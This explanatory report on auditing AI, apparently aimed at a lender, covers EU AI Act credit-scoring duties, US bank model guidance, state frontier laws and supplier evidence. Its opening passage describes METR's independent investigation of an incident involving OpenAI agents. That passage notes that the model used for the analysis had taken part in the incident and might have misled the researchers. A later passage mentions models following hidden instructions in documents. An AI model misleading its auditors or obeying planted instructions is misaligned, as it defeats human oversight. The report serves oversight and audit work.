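At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. To check its coverage, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' communications and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity in that record. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. An auditor can use this check whenever a company selects the evidence,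 as long as the second record is reliable.

The researchers could not read so much material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledges that the model made mistakes and that the researchers might not have noticed if it had misled them. They found no specific case of lying, but a model from another developer would have been more independent.

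OpenAI used its right to redact. It allowed only 30 of the private report's more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning into the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but including it is more useful than concealing how much is missing.

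METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000, but took no payment from the company. The more serious threat to its independence may be its wish for future access. METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that the researchers worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These concerns affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR still stands by its conclusions on the seven questions.

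On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the terms of the investigation and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as accident investigators. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data when the first set proved insufficient. Government air crash investigators can usually demand an airline's records by law, but METR and Redwood could only ask OpenAI for its records.

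## What do regulators require, and who must supply the evidence?

Unlike METR and Redwood, regulators can sometimes demand evidence by law. The evidence they can demand, and who must supply it, depends on what each rule covers. US guidance on bank models covers certain types of model, the strictest parts of the EU AI Act cover certain uses, and three US state laws cover the largest AI developers. A lender can therefore face different rules for two systems that do the same job.

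### US guidance on bank models

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2. The OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models at the same time.

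The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is for banks, so suppose the lender is one. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The lender's boosted trees and a credit score it buys both fit this definition, but a fixed rule such as "flag every loan above $50,000" does not. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

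The guidance divides validation, the work of checking whether a model performs as expected, into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design, assumptions and choice of data. A validator might ask why the lender counts a loan as bad after 90 days of missed payments, or whether a simpler model would do as well.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, as the lender does with its confusion matrix and calibration check.
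- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well when products, customers or markets change.

Validation usually comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should tell users about the limitations and consider restricting how they use it. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the influence to get the model changed.

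A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or methodology, but the same principles apply. The bank, or an outside party, should validate the model, learn about its design and development data, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists simpler expectations for validating vendors' models among the main changes from the 2011 guidance. The bank can do the outcomes analysis with its own loan records, but it depends on what the vendor is willing to disclose to assess conceptual soundness.

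The guidance is not binding, and the regulators state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could not criticise the lender merely for skipping the outcomes analysis, but could act if the lender kept using a failing model and endangered the bank.

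### The gap for language models

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers the lender's boosted trees but not a language model that produces the same flag, whether that model runs on the lender's servers or a developer's. The bank should use its own risk management practices to decide which controls are appropriate for anything outside the guidance.

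Bankers disagreed about the exclusion. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed it, saying that uncertainty about the old guidance had made it harder for banks to innovate. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects that the regulators removed them without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor these models.

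The prediction seems to have been right. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, an association of state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

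In April the federal regulators also said they would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not seem to have done so. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, lists no such request.

On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners. Like NIST, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, how much the system can do on its own and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By this reasoning, a language model that can only add flags for a loan officer needs lighter controls than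 one that pays out loans.

Under the OCC's framework, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt their usual model risk practices to systems that give varying answers or that a third party updates continuously. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. But the framework sets no requirements, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The lender can still use it to prepare for an examiner's questions.

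### When a vendor withholds information

Guidance on suppliers also covers hosted models and bought credit scores, whatever the type of model. Under the current version, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), banks should match their oversight to the risk and complexity of each relationship. In September 2026 the regulators proposed to replace it. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment until December 16.

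Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that some suppliers, particularly young financial technology companies, may not allow site visits or be free to share what a bank asks for. Under the proposal, the bank could decide that other factors make up for the missing evidence, but it would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities. The lender therefore could not excuse a faulty flag by saying that the developer had refused to answer its questions.

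The proposal is less specific than older advice about what a bank should do when a supplier refuses to provide information. In answers that the regulators have since replaced, the OCC (2020) expected a bank to find other ways to analyse an important supplier, add controls to limit the risk and prepare for interruptions. It also expected the bank to record its efforts to get the information and its reasons for choosing the supplier anyway. This is still sensible advice for a lender that uses a hosted model, which could run its own tests, keep its boosted trees as a fallback and file the developer's refusals with its reasons for going ahead.

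### Credit scoring in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score as a high-risk use of AI. Because this entry describes a purpose, it covers all three of the lender's designs. A 2025 European Commission guideline leaves some doubt about whether very simple statistical methods, such as some uses of logistic regression, count as AI, but boosted trees clearly do.

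Using the same model for a different purpose can change the result. The entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud and covers only the credit of individuals, so a system that assesses companies falls outside it.

The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but never those that profile people. Predicting from someone's personal data whether they will repay a loan is profiling. The lender therefore probably could not claim the exemption by arguing that its system only picks out applications for a person to review.

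These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to December 2, 2027. The law firm Cooley attributes the change mainly to a delay in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

Systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the lender launches its boosted trees in early 2027 and keeps the same design, it may not have to comply for years. The exemption is less clear for a hosted model. If the developer replaced the model in 2028, the lender would have to work out whether this significantly changed the design of its own system, perhaps without knowing what had changed in the model.

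### Providers and deployers

The Act places most duties on a high-risk system's provider, the company that offers or uses it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is suitably accurate. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to confirm the result. Most of the evidence will therefore stay in the provider's files unless an authority asks for it.

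The lender is the provider of its boosted trees. It is also the provider if it builds the flagging system on an open-weight or hosted model, because the developer made a general model and the lender turned it into a system for assessing credit. If the lender buys a finished credit score, the vendor is the provider, but the lender would become the provider if it put its own name on the product or modified it substantially.

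In every case the lender is also the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the input data it controls and tell applicants that it uses the system. Before first use, it must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. Cooley notes that financial supervisors remain the main enforcers for financial institutions.

To find out whether a model flags one ethnic group more often than another, the lender needs data on ethnicity, which European law normally restricts. The amended Act lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to it. The lender could therefore compare a hosted model's flags with ethnicity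 records on its own servers, but it could not send those records to the developer for help.

### General-purpose models and open-source exemptions

Developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have separate duties. Since August 2025, they have had to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The summary describes the main sources of data in general terms, so the lender could not learn from it whether the training data included many payslips from self-employed people.

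The developer of an open-source model is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of these models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

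A company that trains an existing model further can become the provider of a new general-purpose model. As a guide, the Commission uses a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. Computing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so the threshold for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be about 5 trillion tokens. If the lender trains the model once on 100,000 loan files of 3,000 tokens each, it uses 300 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The lender would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, but it would still be the provider of a high-risk credit system.

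An open licence does not exempt the lender from the obligations of that second role, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses.

### What a developer owes the lender

A lender that builds on someone else's model needs information from the developer to meet its own duties. The European Union's amended Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to have a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release their models under an open licence.

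This duty should help a lender that uses a hosted model, because the lender already has a contract with the supplier. It fits open-weight models poorly. The lender may have downloaded the weights under a standard licence from a developer that has never heard of it and has no office in the EU. Since the article places the duty on both parties, the lender could be in breach if it has no suitable agreement.

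Another paragraph applies when a company puts a finished AI system to a high-risk use, such as a lender using an office assistant to screen loan applications. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender should check for such a term before it builds anything.

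The 2026 amendments also introduced fines for breaching either paragraph. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both paragraphs apply from the same date as the other rules for credit scoring, so nobody yet knows how much information developers will hand over.

### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate companies that train the most powerful models. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, and SB 315 is also directed at large frontier developers. Using such a model does not in itself bring a lender of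 any size under these laws.

Large developers in California and New York must publish a framework that explains how they manage the most serious risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens the period to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California defines these incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model. The Claude faults of 2025, which made some answers worse for weeks, would not have qualified. Developers report to the state, not to their customers, so the lender might never learn of an incident.

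Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three that requires independent audits, which large developers must have every year from 2028. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they may use none. An audit under SB 315 would not measure the lender's miss rate, and neither would the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### The rules for each design

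The table applies these rules to the lender's three designs and to a purchased credit score from a classical model. It assumes the lender is a bank with customers in both the US and the EU.

| Rules | Boosted trees | Self-hosted open-weight model | Hosted frontier model | Vendor's credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Covered, including the part on vendors |
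| EU rules for credit scoring | Lender is provider and deployer | Lender is provider and deployer | Lender is provider and deployer | Vendor is provider, lender is deployer |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Do not apply | Developer, with exemptions for open-source models | Developer | Do not apply |
| US state laws on frontier developers | Do not apply | Developer, if large enough | Developer, if large enough | Do not apply |

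The US guidance is most detailed for the boosted trees, where the lender already has all the evidence. It excludes the hosted and self-hosted models, for which evidence is hardest to get. The EU rules for credit scoring cover both, but they place most of the duties on the lender, which doesn't have the training data for either model or the weights of the hosted one.

### Duties that nobody can fully meet

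Some of these duties require knowledge that no single party has. The EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be suitable and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends to use the system. For the boosted trees, the lender can check this by comparing its training loans with its current applicants. For a language model, neither party can make that comparison alone, because only the developer has the training data and only the lender knows who applies for its loans.

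The law is unclear about how far this duty extends. If the lender writes a prompt but does no training, it can argue that only its test data must meet the standard, and can show that they do. If the developer's training data must also meet it, neither company can show compliance alone, and the developer is unlikely to let the lender search its trillions of tokens.

The Act also requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. A lender that self-hosts can keep its configuration fixed, but one that uses a hosted model must promise consistent performance from a system that another company can change.

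More access to a model may not be enough to explain its decisions. US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific main reasons if the applicant asks, and many lenders include them in every refusal. European applicants will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. For the boosted trees, the lender can calculate which columns raised an applicant's score. But a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and even the developer, with full access to the weights, can't reliably tell whether they are.

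The lender can avoid much of this problem by using the model only to flag applications for a loan officer, who checks the documents and makes the decision. The officer can then state the real reasons. This fails if the officer routinely rejects whatever the model flags and copies the model's explanation into the letter.

### What supplier documents establish

Suppliers often answer a customer's questions with a standard document. A SOC 2 report describes an outside accounting firm's examination of a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation's procedures for managing AI meet the international standard. A system card is the developer's own account of how it tested a model and what it found.

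| Document | Who produces it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Outside accounting firm | The company designed suitable controls, and in a Type 2 report, they worked over a stated period | Whether the model is accurate, and whether the controls still work |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | The organisation manages AI risks through a defined system, within a stated scope | Whether a particular model performs well |
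| System card | Developer | The developer reports certain tests and results for a particular model | Whether the results are complete, and whether they hold for the lender's prompt and the version now in use |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers only the design of the controls on one date, so a Type 2 report is stronger evidence. Suppose a host's Type 2 report covers January to June 2026 and confirms that only authorised staff could change the live system. This is useful evidence about security, but it would not show whether an authorised change in May made the model worse at reading payslips, or whether the controls were still working in October.

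The lender also has to read more than the auditor's opinion. A SOC 2 report may leave out the company that runs the data centre, and it usually lists controls the customer has to operate, such as removing the accounts of former employees. If the lender doesn't operate these controls, it can't rely on the report's conclusions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may similarly cover one product or office but not the service the lender uses.

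A system card contains the most information about the model itself. It may report how often the model refused harmful requests or followed hidden instructions in documents. But the developer chooses which tests to run and what to publish, and nobody outside the company has to check the card. The lender can use the card to decide what to test. For example, if the card reports that the model often follows hidden instructions, the lender can include more letters containing them in its own tests.

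Whatever documents it receives, the lender still has to measure its own miss rate, because only it has the loan outcomes.

### Dividing the work between companies

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes guidelines that divide audit work by each company's role in a generative AI service. The roles include the model provider, the application provider (which builds a product on the model) and the AI customer (which uses the product). One company can have several roles. If the lender builds its flagging system on a hosted model, it is both application provider and customer, while the developer is the model provider.

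For the lender's first role, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to obtain documents such as SOC 2 reports and check whether they covered AI-specific risks. Auditors should also look for tests by independent specialists and for new assessments after significant changes.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits. The auditor would check that the lender's contracts include audit requirements, that independent assessments cover the lender's own settings, and that staff know what to do when the developer updates the model.

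These guidelines are voluntary, and many of their checks can be met by having a policy or process. A lender could pass such a check with a written process for reviewing model updates and still miss a harmful update because its test set is too small. The guidelines also concern generative AI, so the lender would do better to follow the banking guidance for its boosted trees.

Where the law doesn't oblige a supplier to provide evidence, the lender has to get it through the contract. It could ask the developer or host to:

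- give notice before changing or retiring a model, and keep the old version available long enough for the lender to test the new one;
- preserve server records after an incident and share those that concern the lender's requests;
- report security failures and known faults within a fixed number of days;
- supply a current SOC 2 report each year, with a list of what it excludes;
- answer questions from the lender's auditors and regulators.

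A small lender may have to accept the developer's standard terms, which may offer little compensation. The opinion piece in American Banker states, without giving a source, that vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. A lender that sends 300 applications a day to a hosted model, at 3,000 tokens each and $3 per million tokens, would pay about $1,000 a year, plus the cost of the answers. Compensation capped at a year's fees would not cover the loss on a single $10,000 loan that the model should have flagged.
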